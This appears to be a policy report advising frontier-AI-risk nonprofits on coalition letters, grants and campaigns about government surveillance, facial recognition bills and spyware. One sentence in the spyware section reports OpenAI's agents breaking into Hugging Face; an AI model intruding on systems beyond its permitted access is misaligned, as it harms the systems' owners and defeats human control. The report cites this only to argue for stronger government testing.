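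Courts often accept briefs from people outside a case who have relevant knowledge. Protect Democracy filed one in the Anthropic case for scientists at OpenAI and Google, who wrote that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails" and that the guardrails must exist. A scientist could therefore sign without believing that a company's contract is the right place for the guardrails.

A frontier-risk group could let its researchers sign a court brief as individuals, or write the technical section of a brief that a civil-liberties group's lawyers are preparing. Readers will still associate the researchers with their employer, so the director should see the text before they sign. Either route takes far less time than leading a brief, which also requires lawyers who know the court. Briefs only help when a suitable case exists, and the court sets the filing date.

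A group can also write to an agency instead of Congress. In November 2025 the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, joined a letter asking ICE to stop using facial recognition in the field (*OTI Joins Groups in Calling on ICE to Stop Using a Facial Recognition Tool*, 2025). Such a letter is generally not lobbying, but it carries the same risk of looking partisan as a letter to Congress.

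### A signature among 133 or a letter with three signers

The March letter on Section 702 and the February letter on the Pentagon's AI contracts show how much a group gives up when it joins a long list of signatories.

The 133 signers of the March letter include organizations with strong positions on subjects unrelated to data brokers. Demand Progress's list includes Nuclear Watch South, Grassroots Democrats HQ and No Tech for Apartheid, which campaigns against Google's and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel. It also includes the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah, but a hostile aide will cite only the names that help her case. A group that briefs defense officials would find it harder to explain signing alongside No Tech for Apartheid than to explain the letter's text. It could not have predicted who else would sign, because organizers usually add names until they publish.

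Demand Progress also chose what to publish with the letter. Its press release cites its own poll, in which 12 percent of voters wanted Congress to renew Section 702 without reforms, 37 percent wanted renewal only with significant reforms and 37 percent wanted no renewal. The letter's text fits the second position, but the release's headline sounds closer to the third. A signer who thinks the program is valuable would have to explain the difference to any official who had read only the release.

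Each of the three organizations behind the February letter knew who the other signers were and could refuse any sentence. In the text that Common Cause published, the signers quote Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who called a possible blacklisting of Anthropic strategically unwise. Three organizations can choose a quotation like this with Republican readers in mind.

The letter was strongly worded even though its signers controlled the text. They wrote that the dispute was about whether the Pentagon could "expressly reserve the right to violate the law". The Pentagon had asked for "all lawful purposes", so its defenders could say that the letter reversed its demand. The signers also attributed the quoted phrase "meaningful human control" to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which instead says "appropriate levels of human judgment", an arguably looser standard. Each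 of the three signers had an officer's name under the text, so they were more likely to be asked to defend the misquotation than one of 133 signers would be.

A small letter can be quick. The signers mention xAI's agreement with the Pentagon "this week" and Anthropic's deadline on Friday, so they must have finished the text within days. Organizations that had never worked together would probably have taken longer. The estimate of 50 hours includes 30 for drafting and negotiation, 10 for checking facts, and 10 for the lawyer, the board and calls from journalists. That costs about $5,500, compared with $1,100 for a signature.

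The extra $4,400 is worth spending when the group has something to say that a large coalition would cut, or when its plans depend on officials who would read the list of signers first. If the large letter makes one demand that the board supports, a signature is enough. The group could also send its own one-page letter supporting the same demand on the same day, an option that gets too little attention. This would take perhaps 15 hours, and the group would be responsible only for its own words, but it would lose the partners from left and right who made the February letter unusual.

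### Grants to privacy and civil-liberties groups

A grant lets a frontier-risk group pay people who already know surveillance law. The grantee decides what to say in public, so the group stays out of the daily argument. The group should still expect its role to be public, because a grant does more damage if someone uncovers it later than if the funder announces it.

Funders concerned with catastrophic risk have given little to this field. These are the closest examples:

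- **Electronic Frontier Foundation, $199,000.** Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made the grant in November 2016. According to the grant notice, *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, it paid for preliminary work on policy questions about progress in AI, led by Peter Eckersley. The funder's own copy of *Electronic Frontier Foundation* files it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".
- **OpenMined, $1,661,750.** The Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* describes a system in which publishers keep their data on their own machines and receive a payment for each query. Open Philanthropy had separately recommended $28,320 for OpenMined's research on privacy technology and AI safety.
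- **Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, $157,565.** The money is for an index of how AI concentrates power under all types of government, including mature democracies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025).
- **Foundation for American Innovation, $777,000.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists this as general support. The foundation later urged Congress to ban government purchases of personal data, but it works on many subjects and the grant was not for that one.

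None of these grants paid for a campaign against government surveillance. The closest is one of 13 projects that the Future of Life Institute chose for its program on concentration of power. The project's researchers will review laws and programs on AI-enabled mass surveillance and look for gaps that would allow abuse, according to the institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute told applicants that it would probably reject projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms". A lawsuit over Section 702 relies on such a mechanism, so its lawyers would have had trouble qualifying for a grant.

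In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "Freedom Track" was less relevant to surveillance campaigns than its name suggests. Much of the money went to organizations that the fund's main track might also have supported. Freedom Track evaluators accounted for $504,000 of the $516,000 recommended for Encode AI and $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI. Applications that aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million out of $34.33 million. The published list, which covers most of the awards, does not include the ACLU, EFF or EPIC, though they may never have applied. The fund planned to announce its 2026 results in September, and a director should check those before drawing conclusions about it.

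General-purpose foundations spend more on this work. The Ford Foundation's *General support to protect people against ubiquitous surveillance, technology-enabled discrimination* records $900,333 for EFF over two years, though the grant also covers broadband access and global technology policy. The foundation's *General support and project support for institutional strengthening* records $1,015,000 for Fight for the Future's education fund over one year, more than 40% of what Fight for the Future's two organizations spent in the year to June 2024. CDT received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a joint initiative of several foundations, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

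Money from the AI safety field could therefore make a visible difference. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and expects to spend $1 billion in 2026. One-thousandth of the 2026 amount, $1 million, would be about the size of Ford's grant to Fight for the Future. Coefficient Giving could reply that its money does more good in AI safety, where fewer other foundations give.

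Smaller groups can buy something useful too. The MacArthur Foundation's *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project* lists three grants totaling $95,000 between 2021 and 2023, which included support for five white papers. MacArthur therefore paid at most $19,000 a paper, though other donors may have covered part of the cost. A 300-hour report by the frontier-risk group's own staff would cost about $33,000. Buying the report makes sense if the subject is how police use data, but the group's own staff may be the right people to write about what a new model can infer from that data.

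### Disclosing a grant

Some grants are hard to trace even when nobody intends to hide them. The Future of Life Institute tells applicants that it may pay through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants. That charity is then legally the grantor, so someone who looks up the payment in tax filings may find only its name and not learn who chose the grantee. The institute avoids this problem by publishing its grants on its own website.

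The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) announces $487,000 for reporting on AI and adds that the institute "does not exercise editorial control" over it. A frontier-risk group that funds a civil-liberties group should publish a similar statement, along with the amount, dates and purpose of the grant. It should do this when it signs the agreement, before the grantee has said anything that a critic might attribute to the money.

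Disclosing a grant can raise questions as well as answer them. The Future of Life Institute published its $550,000 grant to the Institute for Family Studies, for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, on 17 July 2026 (*Institute for Family Studies*, 2026). On 16 September, both organizations signed the letter asking the Senate for frontier AI rules. A suspicious reader may conclude that the grant bought the signature. But the Institute for Family Studies already worked on how technology affects family life, so it had its own reasons to sign, and because the grant is public, readers can judge for themselves. That explanation would have been much less convincing if a reporter had discovered the grant after the letter came out.

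The funder should also leave the grantee free to disagree. If a group pays for EFF's work on location data and EFF plans to testify against licensing AI models, the group should not ask it to keep quiet. Nor should the group ask grantees to sign the group's letters. A grantee that wants to sign can mention the funding in its announcement.

The group should check the overhead and renewal terms before it signs. In this program, the Future of Life Institute caps overhead, meaning rent, accounts and similar costs, at 15 percent of the grant. A civil-liberties group with higher overhead has to cover the difference, unless it receives general support instead. The institute also awards grants one year at a time, and renewal depends on reports. That makes a grant easy to end, but an organization that hires a lawyer with the money needs several months' notice before the funding stops.

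### A coalition seat or a campaign

A long-term coalition member sees drafts while the organizers can still change them and hears what legislators are asking for. But the coalition may also issue statements the member has not read. Before joining, a group should get a written promise that the coalition will list it only on texts it has individually approved. If the organizers refuse, the group can ask to observe calls on technical subjects, which would take perhaps 30 hours a year and give it much of the same information.

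Running its own campaign makes sense for a group only if no civil-liberties group is likely to run one on the same issue. The reporting requirements on agencies' use of AI models, described earlier, are a plausible subject for such a campaign. A campaign on the data broker ban would mostly repeat Demand Progress's work.

One funder's standards for AI outreach suggest what a serious campaign requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* offered $100,000 to $500,000 a project and asked for timelines, measurable goals and evidence from earlier movements. The institute strongly preferred professional organizers and said it was unlikely to support "overly partisan" projects. At $111 an hour, $500,000 pays for about 4,500 hours, or two and a half people for a year. Surveillance campaigners have pressed the same demands for years, so a frontier-risk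 group should assume that one year's funding will not be enough.

### A sign-on procedure

A group that expects to sign even two letters a year should write down how it decides. This version is for a small staff.

1. **One person receives every request.** She asks the organizer for the exact text, the recipients, the signers so far, the press release and the deadline for changes.
2. **She checks the letter.** She compares its demands with the group's written scope and its own monitoring proposals, and runs the four partisan checks. Somebody technical checks each claim about AI against its source.
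3. **Two people approve.** The director and one designated board member must both agree. The full board decides if the letter falls outside the scope or accuses a named person of wrongdoing.
4. **The group approves a version.** The email to the organizer says, "You may add our name to the attached text. If it changes, please ask us again."
5. **Somebody records the decision.** The record includes the reason, the hours and whether they count as lobbying. If the group signs, it can publish two or three sentences on its website about which demand it supports and why.

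A group that declines to sign should say whether the reason is lack of time or the letter's content, since organizers will otherwise guess. If it lacks time, it can write, "We can't review this properly by Thursday, so we won't sign. Please don't take that as a view on the letter." If it can't endorse the whole text, it can write, "We support the ban on data purchases but have no position on the warrant rule. We would like to see a version with only the ban."

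A group should withdraw if the organizer changed the text after approval, if an important claim is false and the organizer will not correct it, or if the board adopts a proposal before the letter goes out that contradicts the letter. Criticism from a funder or a politician is not a good enough reason, because withdrawing would show that pressure works.

Before publication, a group can withdraw its signature by emailing the organizer and phoning to check that somebody has read the email. After publication, the recipients have the letter, and a public withdrawal may get more attention than the signature did. For a small error, the group can publish a correction on its own site and ask the organizer to do the same. It should withdraw publicly only if it never approved the published text.

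### When the deadline is three days away

The procedure works badly when a group needs it most. Suppose a draft arrives on a Monday for release on Thursday. The technical reviewer finds an error on Tuesday, and the board member asks on Wednesday for a phrase to be removed. By then 90 organizations have approved the text, so the organizer cannot change it without asking all of them again. The director has to accept the error and the phrase or stay out, and after three days of work she will be tempted to accept them.

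The March letter shows that some checks are impossible in that time. Demand Progress's release of Thursday, 19 March described the House Speaker's plan for a vote as "just-announced" and mentioned an admission that the FBI director had made the day before, so nobody could have read the release or the final list of signers on Monday. A group in a hurry therefore tends to check the demands, which are usually fine, and miss the headline and the other signers, which cause most of the partisan exposure.

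At an ordinary meeting, a board can approve demands in advance, such as "Congress should bar agencies from buying Americans' personal data without a court order." The director and the designated member may then sign any letter that makes only approved demands. They still have to read the text and call the organizer about the headline, but they no longer have to debate the policy. If the organizer cannot say what the headline will be, they can sign on condition that the press release does not name the group.

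Organizers have good reason to set short deadlines, since a letter that arrives after the vote is useless. But the vote often comes later than they expect. Demand Progress expected the House to vote within about a week of its March release, but the House passed its three-year renewal on 29 April, almost six weeks after the release. New letters come out about once a month, so a group that misses one will probably get another chance soon.

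The group should therefore decline by default. If the two people who can approve a letter have not both read the final text by the deadline, the group does not sign, and the person who received the request tells the organizer before the list closes.

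## Two worked decisions on police facial recognition and spyware

The three letters that frontier-risk groups signed in 2026 included no request about facial recognition or spyware, so a board asked to join a campaign on either cannot cite a peer's signature. Suppose two groups are each asked in December 2026 to join one campaign against police facial recognition and another against spyware.

- **The lobbying group** is a 501(c)(4) in Washington with 12 staff. It wants Congress to require independent tests of the most capable AI models and needs votes from both parties. Its written purpose is to prevent loss of control over AI and large attacks that AI makes possible. Two of its engineers test how well models can hack. It also supports identity checks on cloud customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model.
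- **The volunteer group** is a 501(c)(3) with six staff, 3,000 volunteers and spending of $800,000 a year. It campaigns for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems, with inspections of large data centers. Its written purpose counts lasting tyranny as a catastrophe. A third of its volunteers live in New York, and most of them, but not all, vote Democratic.

Both groups cap surveillance work at 2 percent of staff time, or about 430 hours a year for the lobbying group and about 215 for the volunteer group.

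### The facial recognition bills

Of the facial recognition bills considered here, only the one on airports has sponsors from both parties. The *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists three Democratic and three Republican senators, led by Jeff Merkley and John Kennedy. EPIC (2025) says the bill would write into law a traveler's right to refuse a face scan at a checkpoint and stop the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) from making scans mandatory. It is milder than a 2023 bill of the same name, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*.

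Capitol Releases lists six endorsers of the Senate bill to limit TSA facial recognition: the ACLU, EPIC, Fight for the Future, Public Citizen, the Project On Government Oversight and a union of federal employees. None is a group focused on frontier AI risk. Airlines, airports and the travel industry lobbied against the bill, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*, and it did not get out of the Senate Commerce Committee.

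The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which its sponsors reintroduced on 25 September 2026, goes much further. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, the bill would bar federal agencies from acquiring, possessing or using software that identifies people by face, voice or gait, and from using results from anyone else's system. Congress could permit a use only by passing a new act that names the users, the technology and the purpose. To reach local police, the bill would withhold a federal law enforcement grant from states and cities without a similar law.

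IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) names 13 sponsors of the bill, all Democrats. The 2023 version had 15 Democrats and Bernie Sanders, according to Fight for the Future's *Massive coalition throws weight behind reintroduced facial recognition ban bill* (2023). The endorsers that IANS names include the ACLU, EFF and EPIC but no frontier-risk group. That list is partial, and it doesn't show whether anyone asked such a group to endorse the bill.

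Two other bills, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act and one from Representative Bennie Thompson, would restrict immigration agents' use of facial recognition. Thompson's bill would limit the Department of Homeland Security's face-scanning apps to ports of entry. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition* lists five cosponsors for his bill, all Democrats, and describes Republican votes for it as unlikely.

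In October, Democrats and Republicans introduced competing bills on license plate readers (Ludwig, 2026, *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras*). The Democratic bill would cut off federal money, while the Republican one would set rules for how police use the data. If the two parties ever agree on police facial recognition, they will probably agree on rules like these, since Republicans have not sponsored a ban.

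State and local bills deal with the police more directly. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* describes a campaign of 27 organizations supporting four state bills and two city council bills. The state bills cover police, landlords, schools and businesses open to the public. According to the campaign, New York City's police ran more than 22,000 facial recognition searches between 2016 and 2019, and faulty matches have put innocent people in jail.

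Neither IANS nor Biometric Update reports polling by party on the moratorium, and the sponsors of the ICE bill published none. The two directors leave that check blank and rely on the sponsors and the wording. They should not use a poll about airports instead, because a person who dislikes being scanned before a flight may still want the police to use the same software to find a kidnapper.

### What each group decides about facial recognition

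| Test | Lobbying group | Volunteer group |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Fails. Its purpose is to prevent loss of control and attacks, and neither federal bill does much about those | Passes. Police who can name everyone at a protest can deter the next one |
| Conflict with its own proposals | Possible, over identity checks on cloud customers | None. Inspectors of data centers do not need to identify the public |
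| Allies and credibility | No civil-liberties group has said that an endorsement would bring help on AI testing | The New York coalition, some of whose members might come to its own events |
| Partisan cost | Low for the airport bill, high for the moratorium | High for the moratorium, moderate for the New York bills |
| Added value | Close to zero. It cannot change the airlines' minds | Real but small: about 1,000 volunteers who can attend hearings and call legislators |
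| Drift | High, since the subject is outside its purpose | High, since volunteers may find this campaign easier to explain than a treaty |
| Law and money | No legal limit on lobbying, but its grant for model testing cannot pay for this | Within its limits if it counts the hours |
| **Decision** | Endorse neither bill, and answer technical questions if asked | Take a seat in the New York coalition for one legislative session, and do not endorse the federal moratorium |
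| **What would reverse it** | A bill with sponsors from both parties on using frontier models to search camera footage | A coalition that lists it on statements it has not approved |

The airport bill protects a reasonable preference but does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A traveler who refuses a face scan still shows an identity document, so the government knows who is flying either way. The bill will still appeal to the lobbying group because it has Republican sponsors and respectable supporters, and endorsing it would take an afternoon. But the Senate Commerce Committee also oversees the agency that writes federal standards for testing AI, so the group would be using time with the committee's staff on airports that it could use on AI testing.

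The moratorium is more relevant to preventing lasting tyranny, because it would stop agencies from building the systems at all. Governments would still have their passport and driver's license photos, and a lawless president could buy the software and run it on them. But that would take time, and agencies would not be collecting new scans in the meantime. Three advocacy groups say that the department keeps the data from its face-scanning app for 15 years, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. If so, the next three presidents could search a scan made today.

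The lobbying group finds its conflict with the moratorium only by reading the bill. A cloud provider might confirm a customer's identity by matching a selfie to a passport photo, then report the customer to the Commerce Department. The moratorium would bar federal officials from using information "derived from" another party's facial recognition, so Commerce might be unable to act on the report. A lawyer would have to determine whether the clause reaches that far. Asking the sponsors for an exception would be a better use of the group's time than endorsing the bill or publicly objecting to it.

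Neither group should assume that the case for a ban is obvious. The moratorium covers searches of recorded images as well as live scanning, so a federal agent could not use software to identify a kidnapper recorded by a shop's camera. People who accept that loss tend to agree with EFF that the government should not use facial recognition at all, even if the software never made a mistake. Someone who objects mainly to errors should prefer rules on accuracy and on what police must do before an arrest. The volunteer group agrees with EFF about police at protests but has not debated cases like the kidnapper's, and it should do so before its volunteers testify.

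An AI risk group should also check the campaign's numbers. The moratorium's sponsors say that some demographic groups are "up to 100 times" more likely than white men to be misidentified. That is a maximum, and error rates vary between algorithms, so the useful questions for a hearing are which algorithm the New York police use and how it performs.

The volunteer group stays out of the federal campaign because it has conservative members and the sponsors call the technology racist and a tool of authoritarianism. It also has little to add in Washington, where dozens of organizations already backed the 2023 bill. In New York it can supply people, which a coalition of lawyers and advocates may well lack.

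A coalition seat takes about 150 hours a year, or at most about $11,000 of staff time at this group's level of spending. Because the group spends $800,000, it may spend up to $145,000 on lobbying, of which $36,250 may be grassroots. When it asks its own members to call a legislator, the cost counts as direct lobbying, and volunteers who give more than a token amount of time count as members. Asking the public to call, or asking members to get their neighbors to call, counts toward the smaller grassroots limit, which a street campaign could use up quickly.

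The federal and state bills both lapse around the new year, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them, so both groups have some time. The volunteer group can ask for the new state bill on police use, read it, and then join the campaign.

The lobbying group can still comment on surveillance without supporting a bill. In February, Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI did so in RealClearWire's *AI Surveillance Should Scare Both Democrats and Republicans* (2026). He wrote about face scans, license plate readers and Palantir for readers who worry about ICE and those who worry about "Big Government", and he endorsed no legislation. A similar article would suit the lobbying group only if its board had first decided that the group should work on surveillance.

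### What is known about government spyware

In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order barring federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) lists the Trump administration's reversals as of May, which include lifting sanctions on three people linked to the spyware Predator and temporarily reviving an ICE contract. It does not list repeal of the order, but a president can revoke an order with a signature, so anyone who plans to defend it should check that it is still in force.

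NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, is on a Commerce Department blacklist. It has hired a close ally of the president as its chairman and is lobbying to have the restrictions removed.

The ICE contract was with Paragon, which makes the phone-hacking tool Graphite. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) and NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) give the sequence:

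1. In 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon for an unspecified product, and the Biden administration paused it to check whether it complied with the order.
2. In August 2025 the Trump administration reactivated it.
3. On 20 January 2026 ICE closed the contract out.
4. On 1 April Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, told three Democratic members of Congress that he had approved spyware for use against terrorist organizations and fentanyl traffickers.
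5. In May the department said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it.

Lyons acknowledged the spyware ten weeks after the Paragon contract had closed. ICE may use a different tool, reach Paragon's through a third party, or have stopped using it. The department declined to say whether ICE still has access. A letter with the claim "ICE uses Paragon's spyware" may therefore be wrong, and so may the policy brief by Gibbons-Shapiro that describes ICE as a user. A safe wording is "ICE has acknowledged approving commercial spyware and has not said which."

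Evidence of abuse is stronger abroad. WhatsApp found about 90 users in various countries who had been targeted with Graphite, including journalists and activists. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab confirmed that some were Italian. Paragon says it ended its contracts with Italy's intelligence agencies after they declined its help to find out whether they had used the tool against a journalist. Lyons wrote that ICE's use of Graphite would comply with the Constitution. Representative Summer Lee, who had asked him about it, said he did not explain who could be targeted or on what legal basis.

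Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In 2025 it produced a non-binding code of practice for governments. The code is still useful to campaigners because it covers the whole trade, including companies that find and sell software flaws, while the US order covers only what American agencies buy.

### Where frontier models come in

Spyware like Graphite depends on flaws in software. The attacker sends something the phone processes automatically, such as a message or an image, and a flaw in the software that handles it lets the attacker's code run. When the software's maker fixes the flaw, the spyware company needs another one.

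An AI model that is good at finding flaws in code would make it cheaper to find the ones spyware exploits, so governments that cannot afford Paragon's spyware might build their own. The same model would help phone and app makers find the flaws first, and nobody knows which side will gain more. Graphite was infecting phones by early 2025, when models were much weaker at this work than they are now, so spyware does not depend on frontier AI. The concern is that frontier AI could lead to new tools and let more people have them.

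Spyware is closer to what frontier-risk groups know than anything in the facial recognition bills. Some of these groups already study how well models hack, and several asked for tougher government tests after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Spyware also threatens AI companies. Someone who takes over an engineer's phone may be able to steal a model or read messages from a colleague who is about to report a safety problem.

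### What each group decides about spyware

| Test | Lobbying group | Volunteer group |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Passes. Its purpose covers attacks that AI makes possible, and spyware could help somebody steal a model | Passes. Critics and whistleblowers need phones that nobody else can read |
| Conflict with its own proposals | Real but fixable, over the flaws that government tests would reveal | None |
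| Allies and credibility | Access Now and others who work on spyware may want estimates of what AI adds | Some goodwill, from people who do not work on AI |
| Partisan cost | Low for a letter about national security, high for one about ICE | The same, but its volunteers would mostly talk about ICE |
| Added value | High for a technical report, low for a signature | Low. The decision is the president's, and there is no vote to call about |
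| Drift | Low, because its engineers do this work already | Moderate |
| Law and money | No obstacle. Its testing grant may cover the research | A letter asking officials to keep the order is not lobbying |
| **Decision** | Brief officials of both parties and publish a technical report | Sign one suitable letter, and do no more |
| **What would reverse it** | Tests showing that the best models add little to what spyware companies can already do | A vote in Congress on writing the order into law |

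The lobbying group's conflict comes from its main proposal. If federal evaluators test whether a model can break into phones, they will learn about flaws that the phone's maker has not fixed. Another agency could ask for a list of those flaws, and a safety law would then supply the government with material for spyware. The group should amend its proposal so that evaluators must report every such flaw to the company that can fix it. Some national-security officials will object because they could no longer use the flaws. The group may have to accept a compromise, such as a short delay before disclosure, during which agencies could still use them.

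The group can spend 30 of its 430 hours on two briefings, one for each party's staff, and 300 on the report, leaving about 100. The report should focus on how much AI models released in the past year have reduced the time a skilled person needs to find a usable flaw in a phone. Publishing a working attack would help the wrong people, so the group should publish success rates and hours saved instead, and report any flaws to the manufacturers first.

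The report should also keep ICE out of its argument. The lawmakers known to have questioned the agency are Democrats, including Senator Gary Peters, in CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. A Republican can defend the 2023 order without discussing immigration, because it protects American officials from foreign tools that have already targeted some of them. The group will still annoy people around the president who want the restrictions lifted, but its board might accept that because spyware, unlike airport scans, is central to the group's purpose.

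The volunteer group agrees with all of this but should do much less. It has nobody who could write the report, and calls to Congress would not make the president keep an executive order. DHS will not say what ICE has, so volunteers would be handing out leaflets about a contract that may have ended. The group should sign the letter, which would take 10 of the 65 hours left after the New York campaign. The letter should ask for the order to stay in force and for ICE to disclose which tools it has approved. If Congress scheduled a vote on making the order law, the volunteers would have something definite to ask for, and the board should reconsider.

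The group has a more urgent interest in spyware because it could be used against the group itself. ICE has used other surveillance tools against people who protested its operations. Spending six hours teaching organizers to install updates promptly and keep volunteer lists off their phones would protect the group's members whatever the president does, and the group wouldn't need to take a position to do it.

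Both boards could read the same facts and each other's minutes and still not change their votes. The lobbying group would have no volunteers to send to the New York campaign. The volunteer group would have to hire an engineer to write the technical report, and that expense would use up its cap for the year in about six weeks.
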